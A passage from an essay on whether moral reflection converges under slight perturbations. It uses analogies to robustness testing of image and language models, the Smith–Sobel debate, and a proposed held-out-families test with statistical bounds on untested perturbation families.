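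"Representative" is also ambiguous. It could mean that endpoints agree about as often, on average, under other slight changes as under A. That average can be high even when reflection often leads people to different endpoints. Suppose 1,000 possible starting points lie in a row, and neighbours differ in one small judgment. Reflection leads from the first 500 to endpoint P and from the rest to endpoint Q. Only one of the 999 neighbouring pairs is split, so moving someone one place leaves their endpoint unchanged 99.9% of the time. But two people who start at random places reach different endpoints about half the time.

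Agreement without exception would be much stronger evidence. If no small step changed the endpoint, and small steps connected every pair of starting points, there could be only one endpoint. But no realistic study could check every step, and small steps may not connect human values to those of every possible being.

### Resemblance and breadth

One could defend the claim that A is representative by pointing out that other slight changes resemble it. The experiments on images offer some support, since Mintun and colleagues could often predict a network's errors from how similarly it represented the training images and the test corruption. But their measure used the network's internal activity, and nobody has an equivalent measure for deliberation, so the idea that reordering cases is much like rewording them is a guess.

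Researchers could try to build such a measure by recording the intermediate steps of reflection, such as which judgments people revise and which principles they consider. Two changes that led to the same early revisions would count as similar. If endpoints then differed more often under changes less similar to A, similarity to A would help predict the results for untested families.

Analogies between image classifiers and deliberation are weak. A trained classifier applies a fixed calculation to a picture, whereas a person can notice that the order of the cases influenced an earlier judgment, look for new arguments and revise the standards for assessing them. Classifiers also learn from examples with correct labels, and moral questions don't come with such labels. Image experiments are therefore poor evidence about whether moral reflection succeeds or fails in similar ways. They show only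 that two changes that seem alike can't be assumed to be alike without separate evidence.

Stable results across many families of perturbation are better evidence that moral reflection converges than stable results under one family. Image networks trained on many kinds of alteration usually handled new corruptions better than those trained on noise alone, but that finding is about training, which changes the network. It suggests that people who have encountered many kinds of argument may reflect more robustly. Testing people under many kinds of change doesn't make their reflection more robust, and the test's value as evidence depends on how the researchers chose the changes.

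Breadth is also easy to overestimate. Smith's original evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. According to Sobel, Smith thought the best explanation was that people were coming to see the same moral truths, and Smith added that argument had helped end disputes that once seemed as deadlocked as today's.

The history of moral argument covers a great many disputes, but Sobel objects that much of the agreement had other causes. The arguments often contained factual or logical errors, or were persuasive because of who made them. Many were addressed to people in no position to object. Above all, the participants usually shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. Words such as "cruel" and "brave" both describe and evaluate, so people who use them the same way already agree about a good deal, and argument may only have helped them notice this.

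History contains many cases, but they come from only a few families. Religion makes this problem worse because, as Sobel notes, much past agreement rested on religious belief and authority. Smith expected the decline of religious thinking to help people converge, but agreement that rested on religion is little guide to what people would conclude without it. Sobel asks for examples in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of the facts and the quality of the arguments.

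### A shared mechanism

Reflection might remove many arbitrary influences in the same way. A person who checks their verdicts for consistency could correct a mistake whether it came from the order of the cases, the narrator's tone or a bad mood. If so, stable results under one family of perturbations would be some evidence of stability under the others.

However, the same mechanism can remove one influence and pass on another. A consistency check can show that two verdicts conflict, but not which one is distorted. In the trolley experiments, people's desire for consistency may even have contributed to the effect of case order on their verdicts. Even when misleading cues acted through the same attention heads in language models, training against one cue gave only weak protection against the others.

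An experiment could strengthen this defence by letting one group compare cases and showing another group only one case at a time. If people agreed despite changes from family A only when they could compare cases, comparison would be the likely cause. Researchers would then need to check that comparison has the same effect under some other families. A few such successes could justify a wider claim than the same number of tests of agreement alone, because they would show why the endpoints agree.

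### A strong pull towards one endpoint

If moral reflection returns to one endpoint however it is perturbed, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a round bowl, researchers don't need to test every kind of perturbation. Smith held a similar view in 1994. He expected good reasoners to be drawn to the same moral truths.

But pushing a marble in only one direction doesn't distinguish a bowl from a long trough. Suppose two numbers, x and y, represent a person's views, and each round of reflection halves x and leaves y unchanged. Two people who start 16 units apart, at (8, 3) and (−8, 3), are less than 0.02 apart after ten rounds. Two people who start at (0, 3) and (0, 5) stay 2 units apart. A study that varied only the starting x would show fast, reliable convergence, however many people took part.

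The trough couldn't exist if every round of reflection multiplied the distance between any two sets of views by at most some fixed number below 1, such as 0.9. All starting points would then lead towards the same views. Researchers could look for this early by checking whether people's views move closer together from one round to the next. But the condition has to hold for every pair of starting points, including pairs that differ in ways nobody has tested. In the simulations described earlier, many pairs of agents settled on different endpoints, so the condition didn't hold.

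A strong pull towards a moral view also doesn't guarantee that the view is worth holding. Groupthink can make people's views converge, and so can the evolved attitudes that Street describes. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, some agents ended up with a principle so strict that it ruled out every case.

### When endpoints differ

Divergence under one family does not show that reflection diverges in general, either. A person whose view of the trolley problem depends on which version they saw first may still condemn slavery whatever the order of the arguments. One clear case of divergence refutes the claim that reflection converges under every slight change, but it does not show how common such cases are. The divergence may also mean that reflection is unfinished, since people who still disagree after an hour could agree after a year.

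Some changes ought to alter a moral conclusion. Suppose a cook thinks it is acceptable to boil lobsters alive because they feel nothing, and then learns that they do feel pain. Reflection that led to the same conclusion with or without this information would be over-invariant, but it would score very well on a test that only counted matching conclusions. A good test therefore needs to include some changes that should alter the conclusion and check that they do.

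Which changes should matter is partly a moral question. If the victim in a dilemma becomes the participant's sister, some moral theories treat the change as relevant and others don't. Reaching the same endpoint in both versions would then count as robustness under one theory and as a failure to notice something important under another. Researchers can start with clear cases, such as the weather and the number of deaths, and report disputed ones separately.

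### A test with whole families held out

A test of convergence could hold out whole families of changes, as Mintun and colleagues recommended for image corruptions. Suppose people reflect on a moral question for several weeks by reading, comparing cases and talking to one another, and researchers want to know how far the conclusions depend on arbitrary features of the start. The test would have six parts:

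1. **Fix the terms in advance.** The researchers list the families and severities, and decide how closely two conclusions must match and what counts as completing the reflection. Otherwise they could respond to disagreement by comparing vaguer conclusions, as Sobel warned, or by deciding that the dissenters hadn't reflected properly.
2. **Hold out whole families.** They might use changes of order and wording to improve the procedure, and keep changes of discussion partner and narrator for the final test. If they adjust the procedure after seeing how it handles a new narrator, that family is no longer held out.
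3. **Measure the noise floor.** A computer model can restart from exactly the same point, so its floor is easy to measure. People remember their earlier answers. Researchers can instead compare groups that start in the same way with groups that start differently, though changes in opposite directions will partly cancel out.
4. **Vary the severity.** In the row of 1,000 starting points, moving people one place splits 0.1% of pairs, but moving them 100 places splits 11%. Larger changes can reveal a boundary that slight ones almost always miss.
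5. **Combine families.** Suppose two independent reasons support a conclusion, and either is enough. If one change leads people to overlook the first reason and another leads them to overlook the second, the conclusion survives each change alone but not both together.
6. **Report each family separately.** If nine families each alter 2% of conclusions and a tenth alters 42%, the average is only 6%.

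Tests of this kind could not establish convergence among all possible beings, but they could support narrower claims, which might be enough for some purposes. For example, the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes wouldn't need every moral question to have one answer, because it could leave a question open if the answers differed under any of the families of perturbations.

### How many families are enough

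Suppose a share q of all families would make reflection fail the test. If researchers draw k families at random, the chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − q)^k. When all k pass, the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
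| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

After three passes, the data are still compatible with failure under most families. With ten families tested, a single failure raises the upper bound on the share of families that fail from 26% to 39%.

Testing more cases within each family doesn't lower these figures. Suppose researchers test 1,000 randomly chosen cases in each of three families and find no failures. They can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of cases fail in any one of those families, but the bound on untested families is still 63%. The study of Reddit dilemmas covered thousands of posts but only eleven kinds of edit.

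If every value of q from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after k passes the chance that one more random family passes is (k + 1)/(k + 2), or 92% after ten passes. The chance that the next ten all pass is only 11/21, or 52%. This second figure is much more relevant to a claim about slight changes in general, because such a claim covers many families.

Both calculations assume that the researchers drew the families at random, which is doubtful because there is no complete list to draw from. Researchers test the changes they think of and can easily produce. If these are milder than average, the true share of failures may be well above the bound, but if researchers look for changes likely to cause failures, the bound will be too pessimistic. Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose new image corruptions that were unlike the old ones, which is a harder test than a random draw.

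It is also unclear what counts as one family. Quotation marks and spaces around a prompt, which affected some language models very differently, could count as two families or as two members of one padding family. A researcher who divides changes of order into ten families, one each for cases, arguments, speakers and so on, can report ten passes and a bound of 26%. If the ten always pass or fail together, they provide no more information than one family, for which the bound is 95%.

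The formula also gives every family equal weight, although some kinds of change are much more common than others. A procedure that fails for 5% of families could still fail most people if those families include a common one, such as a change in which friend someone talks to first.

Researchers could reduce these problems by asking people with opposing moral views to nominate changes before they see the procedure, merging overlapping nominations, and drawing families at random from the resulting list. The bound would then apply to that list, but not to kinds of change that nobody nominated.
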